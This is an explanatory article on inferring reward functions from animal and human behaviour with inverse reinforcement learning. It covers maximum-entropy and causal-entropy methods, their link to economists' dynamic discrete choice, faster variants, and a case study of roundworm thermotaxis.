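# Inferring reward functions from animal and human behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

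## What does it mean to infer a reward function from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring the goals that behaviour appears to serve. An analyst takes a step-by-step record of what an animal or person did and looks for a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. Under that rule, the recorded behaviour should be a sensible way of collecting high numbers. Computer scientists posed the problem in the late 1990s, partly with animals in mind, and researchers have since applied IRL to worms, mice and people.

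Suppose an experimenter lets a thirsty mouse into a dark maze, with a water spout at the end of one passage, and records its path. The recording shows every turn the mouse made, but not why. Some turns lead to the spout, while others lead down passages that have never held water or back towards the entrance. Thirst alone may explain the whole path if the mouse is a poor navigator, or the mouse may also value exploring new places or staying near the way out. IRL calculates which rewards could explain the path, but it needs a model of the maze and a model of how a mouse would choose its turns given what it wanted.

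### The model

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ. In the maze, the states are places and the actions are the directions the mouse can take from each one. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. They are nearly trivial here, since a mouse that turns left arrives in the left-hand passage.

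"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and the policies that analysts fit normally depend on the present state alone. The state therefore has to include whatever affects the animal's choices. For example, a mouse that has just drunk will behave differently at a junction from one that has not, so the state has to include thirst as well as location. Alternatively, analysts can let the reward drift over time, as *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) does in an analysis that includes mice navigating a maze.

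The reward function r(s,a) is the number attached to taking action a in state s, for instance 1 for drinking at the spout and 0 for everything else. The word can mislead. In an animal laboratory "reward" usually means the drop of water. In IRL it means the number in the model, and an analyst may well end up with a positive number for a corner where the experimenter put nothing at all. To keep the search manageable, analysts often build the reward from features, which are measured properties of a state or action such as distance to the spout or time since the last visit. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a weighted sum:

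r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a)

Each φ is a feature and each w is the weight the agent seems to give it. Inferring the reward then means finding the weights.

A policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state, such as an 80 per cent chance of turning left at a given junction. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward loses by arriving one step later. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there onwards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value Q(s,a) of an action is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first:

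Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

The same quantities can be defined for tasks other than mazes. *NeuRL* (2022) defines them for a rat that holds down a lever until it feels a vibration, lets go within 0.6 seconds and goes to a port for its reward.

Suppose a mouse is at a junction where the left passage leads to a drink of water in two steps and the right passage in four. Drinking gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, and the trial ends with the first drink. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, turning left has a value of 0.9² = 0.81 and turning right has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If γ were 0.99, the values would be about 0.98 and 0.96, so the longer route would be worth almost as much as the shorter one.

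A perfect maximiser would turn left every time, however small the gap. Real animals do not, and this creates an awkward problem for inference. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the best policy in a Markov decision process is generically a fixed choice in each state, so a model of perfect choice cannot explain two different turns at the same junction. A single right turn would rule out the reward function altogether. The common remedy is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

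π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ), summing over all the actions b open to the agent in s

The temperature σ controls how noisy the choices are. At σ = 0.01 the mouse in the example almost never goes right. It turns left about 82 per cent of the time at σ = 0.1 and 54 per cent of the time at σ = 1. Economists tend to explain the noise by assuming that the agent always takes its best option but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see, such as a smell in the right-hand passage. In the IRL literature, the agent instead has a direct preference for mixing its choices. Rawat and Rust show that, under standard assumptions about the hidden influences, both explanations give the same choice probabilities.

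### Running the model backwards

IRL infers a reward function from a policy, or from a sample of the behaviour it produced, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In his version, the analyst has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment that includes the agent's own body, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Meeting these requirements for the mouse is demanding, because the analyst needs recordings from more than one situation and some account of what the mouse can sense in the dark and how much effort a turn takes. Many later studies use less information.

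Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of them require the analyst to know the agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do in every state. The third works from a finite set of observed paths, which is all anyone ever has for an animal. Arora and Doshi's later definition is close to this third case. The analyst has a Markov decision process with the reward missing and a set of perfectly observed paths, and must find the reward that best explains those paths.

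Ng and Russell wanted to infer reward functions from behaviour for two reasons, and later methods have served both. The first was to build agents that behave well in domains where it is hard to write down what "well" means. Driving is the standard example, because a driver balances speed against distance to other cars and many other things. The second was that they saw reinforcement learning as a possible model of how animals and humans learn, and such a model needs a reward function. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A biologist may be fairly sure that a bee cares about nectar and the length of the flight, but have no idea how many metres of flight a drop of nectar is worth to it. The biologist has to estimate these weights in the reward function from the bee's choices.

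The general idea is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL). Rudolf Kalman studied a similar inverse problem for simple control systems in 1964, and from the 1980s economists estimated people's preferences from sequences of decisions, an approach they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust compare the economists' methods with IRL and find that the two fields started independently and arrived at much the same mathematics.

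### Neighbouring problems

Much of what looks like IRL is imitation. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, an analyst records which action the mouse took in each state and trains a model to reproduce the pattern. For the maze, the result is a table of how often the mouse turned each way at each junction. The table may be very accurate, and making it requires no assumption that the mouse had a goal.

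Inferring a reward function is easily confused with imitating behaviour because engineers also use IRL for imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough for a robot that only has to perform well, but it means biologists can have a model that closely reproduces an animal's behaviour with the wrong reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who applied Bayesian statistics to IRL, therefore treat learning the reward and learning the policy as separate tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that whether the inferred preferences are the true ones hardly matters for imitation, as long as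 they help, but matters a great deal when the aim is to learn what an agent wants. Research on animals and humans nearly always has the second aim.

Psychologists and neuroscientists have a different and much larger tradition of fitting reinforcement-learning models to behaviour, in which the reward is not in question. The experimenter hands out juice or coins, writes down how much, and wants to know how the subject learns from it. In a typical model the subject compares what it got with what it expected. The difference is the reward prediction error,

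δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the subject then moves its estimate V(s) by a fraction α of that error. The unknowns are the learning rate α and the temperature. Niv (2009) describes the use of a single numerical reinforcement signal to direct learning as the thing that all such models have in common. Once fitted, the model supplies an estimated prediction error for every trial, and ALPN Lab's *Fundamentals of cognitive modeling and reinforcement learning* explains how researchers then search brain scans for regions whose activity follows it.

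Reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and learns a policy. IRL infers an unknown reward from behaviour, and its standard form assumes that the policy has already been learned. Whether that assumption fits depends on when the animal is observed. On its first night in the maze, the mouse has not yet found the spout, and it wanders largely because it is still learning. An analyst who assumed that the mouse already knew the layout would have to explain the wandering by placing rewards in the empty passages.

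Some psychologists also claim that people do something like IRL in their heads. Someone who sees a stranger pat one pocket after another soon concludes that the stranger has lost something, and a number of researchers model this inference as planning in reverse, from actions to goals. This is a hypothesis about the observer's mind, and brain-imaging experiments have tested it. By contrast, a scientist can fit a reward function to a crawling worm's track without assuming that the worm infers anyone's goals.

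### What a reward function is good for

Ng and Russell argued that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a table of turning frequencies, even when the table describes the mouse accurately. In a maze with 60 junctions and three ways to go at each, the table holds 120 independent numbers. A reward function that gives water a value of 1 uses a single number, and if it reproduces most of the table, it has explained something about the mouse's behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise holds that the reward can, in certain cases, reveal more about the structure of a task than the policy does.

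But a reward function that can take any value for every junction and every turn has 180 numbers in this maze, more than the table it is meant to summarise. It becomes compact only when the analyst restricts it, usually to a handful of features, and the restriction is then part of the hypothesis. The slides from McGill University list the succinctness of rewards as a presupposition.

The stronger argument for inferring a reward function is that it can remain useful when the environment changes. Suppose the experimenter blocks the short passage on the left. The table still gives an 82 per cent chance of turning left, because it summarises what the mouse did before. Water is still worth 1, so the analyst can keep the reward function, add the barrier to the transition probabilities and recompute the values. Turning left now wastes a step and has a value of 0.59, while turning right is still worth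 0.66. At the same temperature, the model predicts a right turn about two times in three, assuming the mouse has discovered the barrier and is no more erratic than before. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell made the general point in 1998 that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while leaving the reward intact.

Rawat and Rust give a human example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and seldom varied the rate, so past behaviour offers little direct guide to what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same buyers would act under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These are predictions from a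 fitted model, not observed outcomes, but a summary of past purchases could not have produced them. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy learned by imitation from the intact body failed completely, but the ant could learn a new, crawling gait with a reward function inferred by a form of IRL.

That ant was simulated, and the claim needs more care with real animals. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a reward can do this "in principle". The qualification concerns the first of two recurring difficulties in the subject, which is that many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this the key issue. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and anything the mouse does is optimal. Researchers therefore say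 that the reward is only partially identifiable from behaviour.

The other difficulty is that inferring reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how an agent with a given reward would act. Softmax choice is one such rule. Skalse and Abate observe that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, and that most IRL methods instead assume some version of noisy optimality. When the assumed rule doesn't match how the behaviour arose, the model is misspecified, but the calculation still returns a reward function.

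## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning work?

Many reward functions can explain the same recorded behaviour, so an analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the principle of maximum entropy from statistical physics, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. Under this principle, someone who knows only a few averages should choose the probability distribution that fits them and adds as few other assumptions as possible. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Drivers don't always take the best route, and earlier methods had trouble when no reward function made the recorded behaviour clearly better than every alternative. Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this problem by giving a probability to every path the driver could have taken.

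### Matching the averages

A path is the whole sequence of states that an animal passes through. Its feature counts, f(path), are the totals of each feature along the way, such as drinks taken or metres run. The analyst averages these counts over the recorded paths to get f̃, and requires the model to reproduce that average:

Σ P(path) f(path) = f̃, summing over all possible paths

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total reward of a path is θ·f(path), where f(path) is the path's feature counts and θ is the weights written earlier as w. A model that matches the animal's average feature counts therefore collects the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng based their 2004 algorithm on this fact, but many different policies can produce the same averages, and they had no principled way to choose one.

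Suppose a small maze has three paths, only one of which reaches water. The only feature is 1 for that path and 0 for the other two, and a mouse takes the water path on 60 per cent of its runs. Matching the feature's average fixes the probability of the water path at 0.6, but does not determine how to divide the remaining 0.4 between the two dry paths.

Entropy settles the matter. It measures how spread out a distribution is:

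H = −Σ P(path) ln P(path)

If one dry path gets all of the remaining 0.4 probability, the entropy is 0.67. If each dry path gets 0.2, the entropy is 0.95, the highest possible value when the other path has probability 0.6. Maximum-entropy IRL therefore splits the 0.4 evenly, because no feature distinguishes the two dry paths. The real mouse may well prefer one of them, perhaps because it is wider, but the model will not capture this preference until the analyst adds a feature for width.

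### From entropy to a choice formula

The general solution takes a few lines of calculus. The analyst maximises H subject to two constraints: the features must match and the probabilities must add up to 1. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint pulls on the solution. With θ for the feature constraint and λ for the other, setting the derivative with respect to P(path) to zero gives

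−ln P(path) − 1 + θ·f(path) + λ = 0

Solving for P(path), and choosing λ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(path)) over all paths

The multipliers θ, introduced to enforce a constraint, serve as reward weights in the resulting distribution over paths. Two paths with equal total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

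This formula fixes the temperature at 1, so the size of θ reflects both how much the animal wants something and how consistently it pursues it. If one mouse has a θ of 2 for water and another has a θ of 1, we cannot tell from their path choices alone whether the first wants water twice as much or wants it equally and is half as erratic.

### Finding the weights

The remaining task is to find θ. Ziebart and colleagues show that maximising entropy under the feature constraint comes to the same thing as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The average log-likelihood of the recorded paths is

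L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

and its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is the observed features minus the expected ones:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path)

If the animal drinks more often than the model predicts, the algorithm increases the weight on water. When the animal's average matches the model's, the gradient is zero and the search ends.

For the three-path maze, Z is exp(θ) + 2, so the predicted probability of the water path is exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 2). At θ = 0 this is 1/3, and the gradient is 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267. Adding the gradient to θ gives 0.267, which raises the prediction to 39 per cent. Two more steps bring θ to 0.47 and then 0.63. The search ends where exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + 2) = 0.6, so exp(θ) = 3 and θ = ln 3, or about 1.10. The water path is then three times as likely as either dry one, so the predicted probabilities are 60, 20 and 20 per cent.

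When the reward is linear in θ and actions have deterministic outcomes, the second derivative of L is minus the variance of the features. L is therefore concave, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. However, L may have no peak at any finite θ. For example, if the mouse took the water path every time, the model would predict too few visits however large θ became. Analysts usually add a penalty on large weights to keep the answer finite.

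Listing the paths is feasible when there are three. A mouse that makes 20 choices among three directions has about 3.5 billion possible paths, so Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm works through the states instead:

1. Guess θ, often starting at zero, and compute the reward of each state.
2. Work backwards from the end of the path. Give each state a number Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from there. The share of Z(s) that comes from paths beginning with action a is the probability of that action, so this step produces a policy.
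3. Work forwards from the starting state, using the policy to compute how often the model expects the animal to visit each state. Multiply the visits by the features to get the expected feature counts.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction of observed minus expected features, and go back to the second step.

The backward and forward passes take little computation for a small maze. They take a lot when the model has many states, since the analyst has to repeat them after every change of θ.

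### When actions have uncertain results

The explanation so far assumes that an action always has the same result. In many laboratory tasks, the same action can have different results by chance. The 2008 paper handled these tasks with an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The approximation weights each action by the average of exp(reward) over the paths that might follow.

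Suppose a mouse chooses between two spouts. The left one always gives one drop of water, while the right one gives two drops half the time and nothing otherwise. Both average one drop. If θ is 1 per drop, the approximation gives the left spout a weight of e, about 2.72, and the right spout (e² + 1)/2, about 4.19. It therefore predicts that the mouse will choose the right spout 61 per cent of the time, even though the reward function includes no preference for risk. The problem is worse for inference, because only θ = 0 makes the two weights equal, so a mouse that chose each spout equally often would appear not to care about water.

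The mistake is to treat the whole path as the animal's choice. A two-drop path is attractive, but the mouse can only choose a spout, and the rest depends on chance. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of a whole path splits into two parts, one from the animal's choices and one from the randomness of the world. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain results. Without rewards, for example, an animal would be predicted to choose a door that leads at random to one of two rooms twice as often as a door that always leads to a third.

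Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept only the part that belongs to the animal. The causal entropy is

H = E[−Σ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)], summing over the time steps t

The word "causal" means that each action depends only on what has happened up to that moment. Future states cannot influence it, because the animal has not seen them yet. The analyst again maximises the entropy while matching the average features, and the solution is a set of "soft" Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked out the ordinary version in the 1950s. With discounting, Q(s,a) is still the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The other two equations are

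V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summing over the actions open in s

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

In ordinary planning, V(s) is the value of the best action. Here it is a "soft" maximum, which exceeds the best action's value whenever there is more than one action to choose from. For example, two actions worth 0 each give V(s) = ln 2, or about 0.69. For the two spouts, the analyst now averages the value itself instead of its exponential, so both spouts have a Q of 1 and the model predicts an even split between them.

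Fitting works much as before. The analyst solves the soft equations backwards, computes the expected features and adjusts θ by the difference between the observed and expected features. If each action has only one possible result, the causal method gives the same answers as the 2008 one. Researchers still start from this method. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to very large populations of interacting agents.

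Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error across all possible animal behaviour with the observed feature averages. They measured error by log-loss, which grows as the probability given to the animal's actual choice shrinks. This is a good reason to use the policy for prediction, but it is not evidence that animals maximise entropy or that θ measures what they want.

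### The same formula from economics

John Rust derived the soft Bellman equations in the 1980s without using entropy. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), he modelled a maintenance manager's decisions and, like other economists, attributed the noise in them to influences hidden from the observer.

In this model, the agent's reward for an action is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a "shock", such as a smell, that only the agent observes. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

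The choice formula depends on how the shocks vary. Rust used the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve that also describes the largest of many random draws. The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks has a known distribution, the logistic, so the chance that action a beats action b is

P(a) = P(ε(b) − ε(a) < Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/σ))

where σ is the scale of the shocks. This is softmax choice between two actions at temperature σ, and the result extends to any number of actions. The average value of the best option, shocks included, is σ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). At σ = 1, this is the soft maximum that Ziebart and colleagues later obtained from entropy.

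Rust's fitting method, the nested fixed point algorithm, also resembles the one used in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. An outer search adjusts the reward parameters to make the data more likely, and an inner calculation solves the decision problem again for each set of parameters tried.

The equivalence holds only if the shocks add to the reward, follow a Gumbel distribution and are drawn independently at every step. A smell that lingered in the passage for an hour would violate independence, because it would push several choices in the same direction. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel and independence assumptions restrictive, and say that economists adopted them largely to keep the computation manageable. The maximum-entropy derivation doesn't assume any shocks, but it produces the same formula, so it has the same limitations as a description of an animal's behaviour.

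### What does the softmax describe?

The mouse in the three-path maze takes a dry path on 40 per cent of its runs. The maximum-entropy formula fits this figure, but the mouse's behaviour has several possible explanations.

In Rust's account, when the mouse took a dry path, that path was the best choice at the time, for reasons the analyst cannot see. The average shock, or unseen part of the reward, behind a choice is −σ ln π(a|s). At σ = 1, this is 1.61 for a dry path and 0.51 for the water path. Adding the 1.10 that the water is worth brings the water path's total to 1.61 as well. The mouse does equally well on average whichever path it takes, because it takes a dry one only when the hidden attraction is large enough.

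The usual IRL formulation replaces the hidden attractions with a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises its reward plus σ times the entropy of its own policy. In the maze, water contributes 0.6 × 1.10 = 0.66 on average and the entropy contributes 0.95, which gives the same total as before, V = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Taken literally, this formulation means that the mouse enjoys being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their policy. Gleave and Toyer interpret the bonus as a device that lets the model treat poor choices as random mistakes.

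A third account concerns the effort of gathering information. Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay (2015) modelled a person deciding how carefully to examine the options before choosing. Entropy measures the effort of examining them, and the best compromise again produces softmax choices. This seems a natural description of a mouse sniffing briefly at a junction in the dark, but Rawat and Rust point out that the model covers a single decision. In a sequence of decisions, what the animal learns at one junction affects what it knows at the next, so the state would have to include its changing beliefs.

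Choice frequencies from one unchanging task cannot show which account is right, but changing the task could help distinguish them. If choices are noisy because information takes effort to get, making the passages easier to tell apart should make the mouse more consistent. If hidden influences are responsible, controlling the smells should make it more consistent. A mouse with a real taste for variety might keep varying its path in both cases. The accounts also differ on whether a dry run was a loss to the mouse, which matters to anyone who wants to treat θ as a measure of its preferences.

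In every version that uses the soft equations, V rises with the number of options, so a passage that splits in two is worth more than one that doesn't, even if both are empty. This makes sense on Rust's account, since more options give more chances of a favourable shock. The effect could be considerable in a maze, which has many junctions.

### Other ways to fit a reward

The algorithm above returns one set of weights without a measure of their uncertainty. Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir's method, starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function and updates it with the recorded choices to produce a posterior distribution over reward functions. In the three-path maze, ten runs with six to the water and a hundred runs with sixty give the same best estimate of 1.10. With a flat prior, the posterior's standard deviation would be about 0.7 after ten runs and 0.2 after a hundred,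 so ten runs would not rule out that the mouse is indifferent to water.

This information is valuable in animal work, where recordings are often short. But the posterior is hard to compute, because it usually requires sampling thousands of candidate reward functions and solving the decision process for each. According to Gleave and Toyer, by 2022 researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) stress that the spread of the posterior normally describes the analyst's uncertainty about a fixed reward, not a reward that varies from one trial to the next. They developed a method for inferring variation in the reward, partly because dopamine signals differ so much between trials.

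Other variants relax the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features. A drop of water may be worth a lot to a thirsty mouse near home and very little to one that would have to cross an open space. A weighted sum cannot represent this interaction unless the analyst adds a feature for it, but a neural network can learn it. The gradient keeps its form, except that the derivative of each path's reward with respect to the network's parameters replaces the feature counts. However, the loss is no longer convex in general, so two training runs can end with different rewards.

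A reward model can also have many parameters relative to the amount of data. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) compared several reward models on the movements of visitors in a museum gallery. The neural network had 1,601 parameters and was trained on 18 paths. The paper's own model, which computes reward from a distance in a curved feature space, had 15 parameters and predicted new paths better, but this ranking is provisional because the test set contained only four paths.

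Adversarial IRL, the method behind Fu and colleagues' crawling ant, gets rid of the need to write down transition probabilities. It trains two models against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the animal. The other is a classifier, called the discriminator, which sees single steps and estimates the probability D that a step came from the animal and not from the policy:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

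When the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator's best output is D = 1/2, which requires f = ln π(a|s). By the soft Bellman equations, ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If each action has only one possible result, this equals r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. The function g can therefore represent the reward, and h the value.

Other pairs of functions give the same f, so g may not be the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the reward, up to a constant, if the result of each action is certain and both the reward and g depend only on the state. Rawat and Rust note that economic problems rarely satisfy these conditions. An animal's rewards probably often violate them too, since effort depends on the action. Several adversarial methods also have to try out the policy in a simulator during training, and Wu and colleagues point out that this may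 be impossible when the only data are a fixed recording of an animal.

### Inverse action-value iteration

Maximum-entropy IRL has to solve the decision process again each time θ changes. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, found a way to calculate the reward directly from the choice probabilities, which they called inverse action-value iteration. They assume softmax choice with a temperature of 1, but they compute the values with an ordinary maximum:

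Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max Σ p(s′|s,a) Q(s′,a′), taking the maximum over the next action a′

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s), so the analyst can calculate the difference in value between any two actions from their choice probabilities. Subtracting each action's discounted future value leaves the difference in immediate reward. If every path ends and never returns to an earlier state, the analyst starts with the final choices, which have no future value to subtract, and works backwards through the states once. Otherwise, the analyst has to repeat the calculation until the values stop changing. In the three-path maze, the reward difference is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = 1.10, as before.

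Kalweit and colleagues state that the method recovers the true reward when the choices follow the assumed rule. However, the equations determine only the differences in reward between actions in the same state, not the overall level of reward there. For example, adding 5 to every action's reward in one state and adjusting the rewards of earlier actions to compensate leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

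A model that uses an ordinary maximum also stops agreeing with maximum-entropy IRL once there are two choices in a row. In such a model, the animal values each passage as if it will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, but it then chooses noisily. The original form of Bayesian IRL makes the same assumption. The soft equations account for the later noise when they value a passage.

Ziebart and colleagues had criticised the ordinary-maximum rule in 2008 using three equally good routes. One route leaves the starting point on its own, while the other two share a first stretch and then divide. The soft equations give each route a probability of one third. With the ordinary maximum, the single route gets one half and the others a quarter each, because the shared stretch counts as one option at the first junction. An analyst who uses the wrong rule will turn this difference into a reward.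 The table shows what each rule would infer about the shared stretch, compared with the single route, if γ is 1:

| Observed choices | Extra reward inferred with soft values | Extra reward inferred with an ordinary maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One third on each route | 0 | +0.69 |
| Half on the single route, a quarter on each of the others | −0.69 | 0 |

Inverse action-value iteration is therefore a different behavioural model, not just a faster way to solve the same one. The taxi data slightly favoured the path-based model. Given the start and destination of 7,403 trips, its most likely route covered 78.8 per cent of the distance actually driven, against 77.3 per cent for an IRL model using softmax choice with an ordinary maximum and 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. This result may not apply to a mouse in an unfamiliar maze, because the drivers knew the city's roads.

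The advantage of inverse action-value iteration is its speed. On a simulated grid of coloured objects, Kalweit and colleagues found their methods up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy methods. A related algorithm, inverse Q-learning, learns from observed steps and needs no transition probabilities. Economists had used a similar shortcut since 1993, when Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller estimated choice probabilities from the data, then used them to avoid solving the decision problem repeatedly. Their method still used soft values.

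These shortcuts need reliable choice probabilities. If a mouse has visited a junction four times and always turned left, the estimated probability of a right turn is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Kalweit and colleagues suggest adding a small constant, but then the inferred dislike of turning right depends on that constant. A model with a few features shared across junctions can instead use the mouse's behaviour at other junctions.

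Researchers who study mice have taken up inverse action-value iteration, especially for models in which the reward changes over time and the analyst has to fit several reward functions. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) both present models of this kind built on it. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues found that inverse action-value iteration predicted behaviour better than causal-entropy IRL even with a single fixed reward. They thought this was probably because it calculates the reward exactly rather than by repeated adjustment. But the two methods also assume different choice rules, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

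## What rewards has the method inferred for animals?

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* remembers the temperature at which it grew up. On a plate that is warmer at one end than the other, it crawls towards that temperature if it had food while growing up and avoids it if it starved. Biologists already knew this when they began to apply IRL to animals, so they could check the method against a known preference. They did not know how the worm finds its way, since it cannot see the plate and wanders a good deal.

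In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) used IRL to study how worms respond to temperature. They raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, and put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate whose temperature ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C. Software then tracked the worms for an hour. The state in the model consists of the temperature a worm feels, T, and how fast that temperature is changing, dT. The researchers left out position on the plate because a worm cannot know it, and included dT because earlier work had shown that the AFD sensory neurons respond to it.

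### Worms and inertia

A crawling worm tends to keep crawling the same way, and an ordinary choice model would interpret this as a preference for whatever lies ahead. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore used a linearly solvable Markov decision process. This model starts from passive dynamics p(s′|s), the chance of each next state if the worm exerted no control. A passive worm keeps its present dT, apart from some random noise, and its temperature shifts accordingly. The worm can depart from the passive dynamics, but at a cost. Its net reward in a state is

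r(s) − Σ π(s′|s) ln(π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)), summing over the possible next states s′

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the worm simply drifts. The model has no separate actions, because the worm chooses the probabilities of its next state directly. The best choice is

π(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)) / Σ p(y|s) exp(v(y)), summing over the possible next states y

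where v(s) is the value of a state.

Suppose a worm is crawling towards the cold end of the plate. With inertia alone, it would carry on 90 per cent of the time and turn round 10 per cent. If turning round leads to a state worth 2 more than the one ahead, the formula gives turning a weight of 0.1 × e² = 0.74 and carrying on a weight of 0.9, so the worm turns 45 per cent of the time. Because this is less than half, an analyst who left out inertia would wrongly conclude that the worm slightly preferred the cold.

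If the passive dynamics made n next states equally likely, the cost would be ln n minus the entropy of the worm's choices, and the model would favour randomness just as maximum-entropy IRL does. The main difference is that an animal that wants nothing follows the passive dynamics in the linearly solvable model, whereas in maximum-entropy IRL it picks among its options at random.

To fit the model, the analyst looks for the values that make the recorded changes of state most probable, then calculates the reward from them:

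r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

Recordings are noisy and cover some combinations of T and dT better than others, so Yamaguchi and colleagues penalised large differences in value between neighbouring states. In a simulation where they had set the true values, the penalty cut the error on fresh data by 88 per cent.

For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C, as expected. Below 20°C the worms favoured states in which they were getting warmer, and above 20°C they favoured states in which they were getting cooler. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this directed migration. The worms also favoured a steady temperature even when it wasn't 20°C, which they could maintain by crawling along a line of constant temperature. Earlier researchers had seen worms crawl in circles this way on plates with circular gradients. The values showed the same pattern here, even though the gradients were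 straight.

The two patterns passed several checks. A model with both T and dT predicted held-out movements significantly better than one with T alone. Simulated worms that followed the fitted values gathered around 20°C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25°C. The researchers also shuffled the temperature records into 1,000 artificial datasets that changed as smoothly as the real ones but contained no strategy. These datasets rarely produced either pattern as strongly as the real data did (p < 0.001 for each).

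However, these are patterns in value, which includes the reward a worm can expect later. Suppose a worm's reward depended only on temperature, not on dT, and peaked at 20°C. A worm at 17°C that is getting warmer will soon reach 20°C even if it just drifts, so its state has a higher value than that of a worm at 17°C that is getting cooler. The values would show directed migration even though the worm had no preference for getting warmer in itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues make the same distinction, treating the reward as the worms' preference and the value as their strategy. They have good evidence that fed worms use dT to reach 20°C, but it doesn't show whether dT matters to the worms for its own sake.

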